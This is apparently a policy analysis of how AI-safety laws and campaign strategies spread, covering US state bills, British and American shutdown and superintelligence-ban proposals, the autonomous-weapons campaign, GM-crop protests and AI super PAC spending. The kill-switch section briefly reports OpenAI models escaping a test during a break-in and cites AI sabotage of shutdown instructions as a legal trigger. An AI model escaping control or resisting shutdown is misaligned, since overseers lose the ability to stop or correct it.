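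New York can't have based its RAISE Act on evidence that California's SB 53 was working, because Hochul signed the act thirteen days before SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. New York's legislators could learn only that a governor would sign such a law and that the main companies could tolerate it. CSIS calls this a possible "lock-in effect", in which the first version to pass becomes the benchmark for the rest. In Shipan and Volden's terms, it looks more like imitation than learning. The spread of SB 53 is good evidence that similar bills can pass, but it tells us almost nothing yet about whether they make AI safer.

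Many of the same people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the code and Newsom's report. Lawmakers in different states coordinated their bills, many of the same campaign groups took part in Europe and America, and some of those groups shared funders. CSIS therefore doubts that the states were importing European rules. For the same reason, similar laws in three states shouldn't count as three independent judgements in their favour.

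Michigan's bill could help show which of these explanations matters more. If OpenAI and Anthropic support it and the audit requirement survives, company support will look more important. If they support it but legislators still remove the audit to match California and New York, fear of conflicting laws will look more important. The test is imperfect because large developers will have to pay for an audit in Illinois anyway, and would pay very little more to comply in a second state that accepted the same report.

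A common template has a drawback for campaigners who want more than disclosure. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that the real question is whether such laws lead to stronger ones or fix a modest standard for the long term. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal law that is built around the same core duties and would override state laws on AI development for three years. All three states let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous. This clause gives Illinois some protection against a weaker federal standard, but it would have no effect if Congress overrode the whole law.

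### Measuring how far a nonprofit's wording spreads

It is harder to measure whether several governments drew on a campaign group's draft than to suspect it. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of borrowing on a less contentious subject. They collected 1,539 pages of AI guidance for schools, published by 35 state education departments and Puerto Rico, and examined whom each document cited and whose wording it used.

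TeachAI, an initiative that the education nonprofit Code.org helped launch, offers a free toolkit with model guidance. Of the 36 documents, 28 cited TeachAI, almost as many as the 29 that cited the main federal law on pupils' privacy. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, while Utah and West Virginia adapted it.

To find copying that nobody had acknowledged, the researchers compared each document with TeachAI's text by computer. They counted 6,239 shared sequences of ten words, and 88 sentences that were nearly identical in meaning. The first number sounds larger than it is because the sequences overlap. A single copied passage of 100 words produces 91 of them:

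- 100 − 10 + 1 = 91

At that rate, 6,239 sequences would amount to about 69 such passages across all the documents. Some matches could also come from a third text that both TeachAI and a state quoted, such as a federal definition.

States borrowed much less openly from each other. Memon and colleagues found 61 citations of one state by another, but only 8 acknowledged borrowing, such as North Dakota's use of North Carolina's plan for putting AI into schools. The other 53 were in footnotes or reading lists. Most citations went to a few states that had published early, but only four states cited California, which was the second to publish. States in the same region were no more alike in their sources than states far apart, and a state's politics had no clear connection with what its guidance covered.

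This is good evidence that a nonprofit can get its wording into official documents by offering a finished text when officials are short of time. The researchers suggest that many departments lacked the staff or expertise to write their own. Frontier AI bills are a harder case, because school guidance isn't binding and no trade association had much reason to fight it line by line.

The method would transfer well. A campaign that wants to know how far its model bill has spread can run the same comparison on every bill in the 50 states, after removing definitions that come from existing law. It should count adoptions separately from mentions, because mentions were more than six times as common in the schools study.

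### Shutdown powers in Britain and the United States

Within a few months in 2026, legislators in both London and Washington proposed emergency shutdown powers for AI and a ban on superintelligence. The British and American versions of each proposal look like copies. One organisation, ControlAI, is connected to all four texts, but much more strongly to the British ones.

| | British shutdown clause | US AI Kill Switch Act | British superintelligence ban | US superintelligence ban |
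|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | By May 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 23–24 September 2026 |
| Sponsors | Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Alex Sobel | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar |
| ControlAI's documented role | Worked on the proposal with Sobel | Publicly supported the bill | Drew up the bill | Shared its own draft ban with congressional offices |
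| Status | No Commons vote; a peer has proposed similar powers | Before the House | No government support | In committee in both chambers |

Sobel's clause, set out in full in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), was an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. It would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. They could have used it if AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise for an emergency, and failing to do so would have been a crime. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could have gone to the High Court.

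In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ControlAI says that it worked with Sobel and that the clause could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The second claim is overstated. The phrase it refers to appears near the end of the clause, in a list of subjects that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months, rather than among the definitions, and the shutdown power doesn't depend on it.

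By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order them to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage.

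Both texts include an emergency power, a duty to prepare for its use and an appeal to the courts, but they have little else in common. The British clause is aimed mainly at buildings and the American one at companies, and their definitions, triggers and penalties differ. If ControlAI's British draft influenced the American one, hardly any of the British wording survived.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) lists ControlAI among the bill's supporters and quotes Connor Leahy calling the bill "a great step in the right direction". Several other groups gave similar endorsements. The endorsement shows that ControlAI knew about the bill and liked it, but many groups endorse bills they did not help write.

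California is at least as plausible a source, since the American drafters could have found most of what they needed in its bills. SB 1047 had already combined a shutdown requirement with a $100 million training-cost threshold, and SB 53 introduced a $500 million revenue test.

The Hugging Face break-in is the obvious shared event, but news of it is very unlikely to have inspired the bill's text. The draft that Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in on 21 July. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, so the news probably affected when they acted and how they argued for the bill. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless describes the bill as a direct response to recent incidents of this kind. Lieu's office also cites the US government's use of export law in June to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable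 models, which was early enough to have influenced the text. Sobel's clause is older than either event.

The draft may not cover the break-in, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's models escaped from a test. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the models got out. Another legislature borrowing the bill would do better to state in the text that a test is no longer controlled once a model gets out.

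After the break-in, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he was pleased American lawmakers were considering powers similar to those in his amendment, and he urged the House of Lords to take it up. He didn't suggest that the Americans had got the idea from him. Whether or not the British campaign had influenced the American bill, it could now use the bill as an example.

By then his clause had failed in the Commons. The government had not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. MPs debated it on 16 June along with many other amendments (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), but it was not among the three that went to a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill went to the Lords the next day without it. Tim Clement-Jones,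 a Liberal Democrat peer, has since proposed similar powers in the Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

Andy Burnham has moved responsibility for cyber security to the culture department, and the head of a cyber think-tank warned that this could stall the bill, Pinsent Masons reported. Campaigners who had spent months getting to know the officials in charge may have to start again with new ones.

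### The two bans on superintelligence

Sobel's second proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, goes well beyond emergency powers. Pinsent Masons reports that it would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, monitor and restrict work that could lead to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes some form of all three measures, as well as the pause on advanced AI and a new federal department.

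The British definition depends on whether a system could make the authorities powerless. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This would ban AI that was only as capable as people, a lower bar than most definitions of superintelligence set. The act also covers systems able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government, which is close to the British idea but worded differently.

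The American pause would also cover many more models than the state laws. The Standard reports that it would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models known to the research group Epoch AI above the states' threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds.

Nobody has documented that Sanders or Casar used the draft ban that ControlAI had shared with congressional offices. TIME had reported that Sanders was preparing a bill before Sobel introduced his, so the American bill was not a quick response to the British one. Shared advisers and the summer's incidents could explain the resemblance, so campaigners shouldn't present the American bill as proof that the British one spread. If ControlAI published its American draft, comparing it with the bill would settle much of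 the question.

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the British government said it would not support a ban because it didn't consider one the right approach, but that it was exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). That left ControlAI room to argue for emergency shutdown powers, which are a narrower national security measure. Clement-Jones's proposal gives ministers a convenient place to put them.

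In Washington, Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. The Senate bill went to the commerce committee and the House bill to the oversight committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as will the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat who helped introduce the ban, wants her party to take it up on the first day of the new Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce all three bills and can correct the definitions before they do.

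## Borrowing from arms control and other regulated fields

The British and American bills to ban superintelligence both call for a worldwide ban, which would need a treaty. Campaigners who want one often look to arms control, because governments have given up whole classes of weapons by treaty before. Stop Killer Robots, originally called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has already applied the methods behind those treaties to a form of AI. Since 2013 it has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then attacks it.

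### What the campaign took from earlier ones

Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, traced much of the campaign's design to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which won its treaty and a Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. Ten organisations formed the new campaign in 2012, and several of them had worked on landmines. So had two of its leaders, Jody Williams and Mary Wareham. They kept the broad coalition, the well-publicised reports and the famous supporters, along with three more specific parts of the strategy:

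- The argument that the weapon can't spare civilians. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants. A landmine can't do that, and the campaigners said a robot couldn't either.
- The ask, a treaty banning the weapon.
- The forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments meet under this 1980 treaty in Geneva to add rules on particular weapons, and they decide by consensus. The landmine campaigners had started there and left when it failed them, and the new campaign kept that option open.

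### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, argued that this strategy was unlikely to work because the campaigners had tailored it to earlier weapons. The paper compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and divided each campaign's strategy into three components.

- Issue: how campaigners describe the problem. A good description is simple, concrete and emotional, and ties the new demand to a rule that governments already accept.
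- Actors: whom campaigners recruit and put pressure on. They most need the gatekeepers, the few established organisations that can put a subject on the international agenda. On weapons, these are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Lobbying, public shaming and alliances with friendly governments also belong here.
- Institutions: where governments negotiate and how they decide. Campaigners can choose a forum, try to reform it or move to another one.

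**Blinding lasers.** Militaries in about thirty countries took an interest in lasers, which can destroy a tank's sensors and the eyes of its crew. Some officers thought blinding an enemy was kinder than killing one. Supporters of a ban responded with medical details of the injury, which was easy to imagine and which surgeons could not repair. The ICRC took up the issue in 1989 and held four expert meetings to persuade governments, without publicly shaming any of them. Sweden and France pushed for negotiations. The United States at first opposed a ban but later led support for one, and it got the narrow wording it wanted, which covers only lasers designed to blind permanently. Governments adopted the ban under the CCW in October 1995, before such weapons were in general use.

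The landmine campaigners had to change the reputation of a weapon that armies considered legal, defensive and indispensable. They published data from field hospitals, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and figures on the cost of clearing farmland. They also cited studies showing that mines had little effect on who won a war. Rosert and Sauer note that the campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary", and other campaigns should not copy this.

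When a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only weak limits on mines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. Governments in this Ottawa Process could decide by a two-thirds majority, and only states that supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. The other governments finished the treaty in 14 months.

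By 2020 the campaign against autonomous weapons had recruited allies as well as the earlier campaigns had, but it lacked much of what they had in the other two components.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots", which is catchy but sounds like science fiction |
| Object | Easy to recognise | Easy to recognise | A function that almost any weapon could have |
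| Evidence of harm | Medical knowledge of blindness | Hospital data and photographs | No typical injury and no casualty data |
| Rule it breaks | No unnecessary suffering | Distinguish civilians from combatants | Human control, which was not yet a binding rule |
| Organisations | ICRC, Human Rights Watch | The same two and over 1,000 others | Human Rights Watch and about 160 others; ICRC close to asking for new law |
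| Governments | Sweden and France, then the United States | Canada in the lead | 30 in favour of a ban, none in the lead |
| Forum | CCW, by consensus | CCW, then a separate process with voting | CCW, by consensus |

The lack of a definition caused most of the trouble. Engineers can add varying degrees of autonomy to nearly any weapon, and it may operate autonomously for only part of a mission. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one and cause the same wounds. Such weapons don't necessarily break the laws of war, and better software might one day make them more careful than soldiers.

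Rosert and Sauer therefore proposed three changes:

1. Argue from human dignity. The objection that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person still holds if the machine becomes very accurate.
2. Ask for a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, instead of a ban on a category of weapon.
3. Stay in the CCW and challenge its habit of deciding by consensus, which the convention doesn't strictly require. In their view, a successful move elsewhere needed about a third of all states and an influential government to lead them.

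The comparison covers two earlier campaigns that both succeeded, so it can't show whether failed campaigns lacked the same ingredients. Rosert and Sauer also accept that they can't rank the ingredients by importance. They say little about how much armies want the weapon, which Horowitz and Macdonald had considered potentially the most important difference. By the 1990s major armies had other ways to do what mines did, but autonomous weapons could help them stop a swarm of missiles or keep fighting when radio links fail.

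Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, later gave two reasons why regulation was so difficult: exceptional military value and how hard autonomy is to pin down. This was a supporter's assessment of the campaign's chances, since Sauer belongs to a scientists' committee that co-founded it.

### How far the campaign changed its approach

The campaign adopted much of this advice, though it had begun changing before the article appeared. In a 2019 paper on what a treaty should contain, it was already asking for a duty of human control. By August 2026, it wanted rules on meaningful human control and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as set out in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

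Governments have largely accepted the idea of human control. On 5 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a report affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The proposed ban on weapons that target people has made less progress. Article 36, a British member of the campaign, pointed out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the draft rules had no such ban and that this was unlikely to change soon.

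The dignity argument has also made little headway with diplomats. Stop Killer Robots now warns of "digital dehumanisation", which is close to what Rosert and Sauer suggested. But the experts' final text dropped its reference to ethical considerations after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The text also limited the rules to the laws of war, on which the campaign had first based its case. The dignity argument may still persuade the public, which was part of the reason for proposing it.

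The campaigners wavered over which forum to use. A CCW conference in December 2021 failed to open negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) pointed to an independent process like the one for landmines. The next year, Stop Killer Robots called the CCW deadlocked. Campaigners then put more effort into the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on these weapons, and 166 voted for another a year later. Neither resolution started treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) blames a small number of states, notably the United States, for keeping negotiations out of the second resolution.

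By August 2026 the campaign was recommending something close to Rosert and Sauer's third change. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can submit a written proposal for negotiations, and the UN must convene them if a majority of the 128 members (at least 65) agree.

Support grew a great deal between 2020, when 30 CCW members wanted a ban, and August 2026, by which time 130 countries supported a binding instrument of some kind. These totals measure different things, and a milder demand attracts more governments. The war in Ukraine had also made the weapons seem much less like science fiction. The new approach may have helped, but the growth in support doesn't prove it.

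### The November 2026 decision

Before the CCW's next big conference, campaigners wanted one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. Russia opened the week of talks by objecting to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society groups. Delegates spent much of the week in informal closed-door sessions and overran the Friday deadline, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

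On 21 November they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, again by consensus. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses another verb, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop" and Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives as "elaborate". The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement.

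Rosert and Sauer were right that a binding treaty would not come easily from the CCW. But they blamed the campaigners' strategy, and the campaigners later changed both their argument and their demand. If those had been the main obstacles, the changes should have achieved more than a promise to develop something.

### Great-power opposition or poor strategy?

Reports disagree about who blocked progress. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel. A diplomat quoted by Head Topics said that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador said that "nobody's innocent". RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing the Guardian, reports that the United States sought a compromise and that Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany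 had earlier called the draft rules ready for negotiation, so they may have been willing to negotiate but not to be bound by the result.

On any of these accounts, opposition from military powers explains the lack of a negotiating mandate better than the campaign's wording. By September, 70 of the 128 members wanted negotiations, which would have been enough to start them in a forum that decided by majority vote.

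But great-power opposition can't be the whole explanation, because the landmine treaty faced it too. Its campaigners got around that opposition by moving to a forum where Russia and China had no veto, and choosing a forum is part of strategy. Rosert and Sauer's advice to stay in Geneva therefore looks weaker now than it did in 2020. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64, and the campaign has twice that many supporters, though no government has yet taken the role Canada played in the landmine campaign.

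Charli Carpenter gave the opposite advice after the 2021 failure, in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had each left the CCW after one failed conference, and Carpenter thought it was time to do the same. Carpenter was certain that governments would hold their next treaty talks somewhere other than Geneva. Governments met in Costa Rica, Vienna and New York, but never to negotiate a treaty. Carpenter had warned that a separate process needed a state willing to host and pay for it, and none came forward.

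A treaty without the main military powers might also have done less good than the landmine ban. That ban changed the behaviour of many states that never signed it, but by then mines were fairly easy to give up. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security, once they thought they needed mines again.

The Article 8 route offers a fairly good test. Seventy members want negotiations, five more than a majority. If 65 of them back a written proposal and talks begin despite Russia's objections, the forum was a large part of the problem. If these members decline to go ahead without the major powers, great-power opposition matters more, even where those powers have no formal veto. Opponents could also argue that governments must adopt any new protocol by consensus, as they did the convention itself.

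### What the Harvard guide would keep and change

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, partly because of the treaty withdrawals. Its four principles for campaigners are to keep their focus on human suffering, work cooperatively, stay committed to international law, and remain willing to adapt, as past campaigns did repeatedly.

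The guide recommends adapting nearly everything else:

- Messages: offer hope, explain that treaties advance in small steps, and show each government how a ban would serve its own security.
- Partners: share staff and funding bids with other campaigns, and approach businesses, racial justice and environmental groups, and even some opponents.
- Targets: spend less time on diplomats in Geneva and New York and more on officials and voters at home.
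- Tactics: support national groups, and use regional meetings to build agreement among states with common interests.
- Tools: use social media, short summaries and opinion surveys. The campaign against nuclear weapons, for instance, now has an online tool that tracks which members of parliament and cities support a ban.

The advice to work in national capitals fits the events of November best. Diplomats in Geneva follow instructions from their capitals, so campaigners who want different instructions have to persuade the people who write them. Anton Leicht complains that AI safety groups ask middle powers to put a global mission ahead of the national interest. His complaint similarly suggests that campaigners should frame their messages around each country's interests.

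The evidence behind the guide is thin, however. All the interviewees work in or around the movement, and nobody has tested whether the new methods work better than the old ones. Appeals to national security are also risky, because the five governments that left the landmine treaty used the same kind of argument to justify leaving.

### The protests against genetically modified crops

European campaigners stopped a commercial technology, genetically modified (GM) crops, in the late 1990s without a treaty. In March 1996 British ministers admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. That autumn the first American shipments of GM soya reached European ports, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth met them with protests. Activists later pulled up trial crops, and newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food".

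The supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most large British chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five EU governments said they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004. EU farmers still grow only one GM crop, a maize planted mainly in Spain.

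In 2004, the sociologist Rachel Schurman attributed the success of the campaign against GM food to the structure of the food industry. Supermarkets competed for customers' trust and gained almost nothing from GM ingredients, so they gave in quickly. Seed companies such as Monsanto stood to lose far more, but they depended on supermarkets to reach shoppers.

Writers on AI have mostly drawn encouragement from this. Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize?* (2023), an essay for people who want to pause AI, treats the protests as evidence that a public movement can overcome strong commercial interests. It also stresses the role of trigger events such as the beef scandal. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace counters the belief that slowing AI is futile by listing many valuable technologies that people have held back, including GM food.

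The case supports the claim that restraint is possible. It is a weaker guide to stopping frontier AI, because early GM crops offered shoppers no obvious benefit, while people who use AI models can see what they would lose. Companies that buy AI services also have more to gain from them than supermarkets had from GM soya. A campaign could still look for businesses in the supermarkets' position, perhaps insurers or banks that would bear the cost of an AI accident.

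The European campaigners also only needed to win in Europe. American farmers kept planting GM crops, and the EU still imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed. A Frenchman who didn't want to eat GM food could be satisfied with that result, but a European ban on superintelligence would not protect him from a system built in California.

Critics of AI campaigns can cite the same history, because national science academies have since found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. The protests are evidence that a campaign can stop a technology, but not that it should.

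### A checklist for comparing sectors

Before borrowing a strategy from another field, a campaign can compare that field with AI on six features. Asking which part of the strategy depended on each feature is more useful than counting the similarities. Using photographs of victims, for example, depends on there being victims, but not on how many companies make the product.

| | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons | GM crops in Europe | Frontier AI |
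|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Thousands | Few, but an injury people could picture | Some reports from war zones | None confirmed | None from loss of control; some from misuse |
| Definable object | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Large models, yes; superintelligence, disputed |
| Military or commercial value | Low by the 1990s | Modest | High | High for seed firms, low for shops | Very high |
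| Producers | Many | Few | Many | Few | Few, mainly American and Chinese |
| Verification | Moderate: mines leave evidence | Hard: other lasers stay legal | Very hard | Easy, with a laboratory test | Feasible for huge training runs, hard for abilities |
| Existing regulator | None | None | None | Yes, with power over approvals | The EU AI Office; weak or none elsewhere |

**Visible victims.** The Hugging Face break-in gave AI campaigners an incident to cite, but it left no injured people they could show the public. A campaign for rules on deepfakes can ask people humiliated by them to speak, but using their stories as evidence for extinction risk would be misleading. The ICRC's work on blinding lasers is a better model here because it relied on experts to describe a harm that had hardly happened yet.

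A campaign can define a large model by the computing power used to train it, as California and New York do. Superintelligence is harder to define, and the British and American bills define it differently. The killer robots campaign got further by asking for a duty of human control than for a ban on a category of weapons. AI campaigners could similarly ask that developers be able to shut down any system they run. They would still need to word this carefully, because Horowitz and Macdonald warned that "meaningful human control" only shifts the debate to what "meaningful" means.

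**Value** is the least favourable row for AI campaigners. Governments gave up mines and blinding lasers partly because they could manage without them, and few leaders think they could manage without advanced AI. ControlAI and its allies answer that nobody could control superintelligence, so it would be worthless to whoever built it. This argument has no close equivalent for autonomous weapons, which armies want because they expect the weapons to obey. If governments came to believe it, frontier AI would be much more like blinding lasers on this measure. Until then, a campaign will probably meet at least as much resistance as Stop Killer Robots has.

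Sauer describes autonomy in weapons as spreading in all directions from many sources, often through ordinary commercial products. Frontier AI has few producers because training a model still takes a huge investment, so a treaty would require monitoring only a few companies. But it would achieve little without the United States and China. When 120 countries gave up landmines, they removed a large share of the world's mines, but hardly any of those countries are building frontier AI, so almost nothing would change if they gave it up.

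The Ottawa Process was fast, but it is therefore a poor model for a superintelligence treaty. The campaign against blinding lasers, which won over the United States and then secured a narrow rule, is closer to what AI campaigners need. A broad coalition could still help if it included countries with leverage over chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment used in chip factories. Talks between the United States and China, the two main AI producers, may matter more. According to RBC-Ukraine, the American delegation in Geneva said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons.

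**Verification** depends on what a treaty limits. Inspectors could probably find a data centre large enough for a record training run and check how its owner uses the chips. They would have much more trouble verifying a limit on what a model can do, for the same reason that nobody can tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it. More efficient training would let developers build equally capable models with fewer chips, so any limit on computing power would need regular revision.

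An existing regulator can help campaigners by making decisions they can try to block. Five governments could freeze GM crops because every new crop needed EU approval. Developers do not need such approval for frontier models in Britain, the EU or the United States, so some campaigners want a regulator like the one for medicines. Without an approval stage, a campaign that copied the GM protests could persuade several governments to object, but those governments would have no approval to block.

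## Applying the crypto industry's election spending to AI

Opponents of strict AI rules borrow strategies too. In 2025, American investors who wanted light regulation copied the cryptocurrency industry's spending strategy from the 2024 congressional elections. Supporters of stricter rules then built a rival fund with much the same structure. Both funds backed candidates in the November 2026 elections.

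### How Fairshake worked in 2024

Fairshake is a super PAC that gets most of its money from the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It and its affiliates put $133 million into the 2024 congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (2026). Their method had four parts:

- A large fund, announced early. Politicians knew about the money well before most of them faced voters.
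- An affiliate for each party. Defend American Jobs backed Republicans and Protect Progress backed Democrats, so the industry would have friends in Congress whoever won.
- Punishment of a few opponents. Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Democratic Senate primary. It spent another $40 million helping a Republican unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who led the Senate Banking Committee.
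- Advertisements about something else. The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026) notes that the affiliates' ads never mentioned crypto. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes the same habit in later crypto ads, which dealt with whatever pollsters found voters cared about.

The method works mainly through fear. A legislator who has never been a target can look at Porter's and Brown's defeats and decide that a vote against crypto isn't worth the risk. This works as long as politicians believe Fairshake caused the defeats, whether or not it did. Brown, for example, was running in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11 points, and might have lost anyway.

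Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, which made the threat look stronger. But the industry mostly chose candidates who were likely to win. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked at 39 candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, a group linked to Coinbase. Forecasters had given 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning.

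The next Congress passed a law promoting stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. Doug Calidas, who works for a group that wants tougher AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that politicians in both parties were afraid the AI industry would do what Fairshake had done.

### What Leading the Future copied

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. It set up Think Big to spend on Democrats and American Mission to spend on Republicans, and planned a scorecard rating candidates. Its strategist Josh Vlasto also handles communications for Fairshake. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and had given Fairshake a combined $23.8 million in 2025.

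The ads also followed Fairshake's example. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the network praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA". In New York it ran ads against Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator running for Congress who had co-written the state's AI safety law. The ads attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Bores replied that he had left because of that work, and that a co-founder of Palantir was funding the attacks.

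Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's election spending almost directly, but two conditions had changed. Crypto's critics in 2024 had no comparable fund of their own, whereas supporters of AI rules had rich allies inside the industry. Leading the Future had also made its motive public, so Bores could tell voters that AI companies were attacking him because he would regulate them. He called this "nothing but a benefit".

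### How Public First built a rival fund

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, and called Leading the Future "the forcing function". Public First has the familiar structure of a lead super PAC, one affiliate for each party, and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Scripps News reported after the New York primary that the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

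It's harder to say how much of Anthropic's money reached the elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its gifts on them. Yet the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million in a single reporting period to the super PAC that backed Bores, according to *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026). That money could have come from other donors, but outsiders can't check because the nonprofit doesn't have to name them. Even if it did, Anthropic's gifts would have freed other money for elections by paying for the nonprofit's other work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also personally gave the network $1 million.

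Public First could protect candidates as well as help elect them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described Leading the Future as warning politicians that it would target them if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First as promising to support those who were targeted. If that promise is credible, the threat deters politicians much less, even when the candidate Public First supports loses.

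### The 2026 results

The fullest tally of both networks comes from a syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried shortly after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter rules, including state laws |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
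| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

If Leading the Future's candidates won both uncalled races, its final record would be 43 of 48, or 90%.

The spending totals are also less certain than they look. They add up to $117 million, but *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that White's tracker counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger figure probably includes state races and general advertising about AI. For instance, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida.

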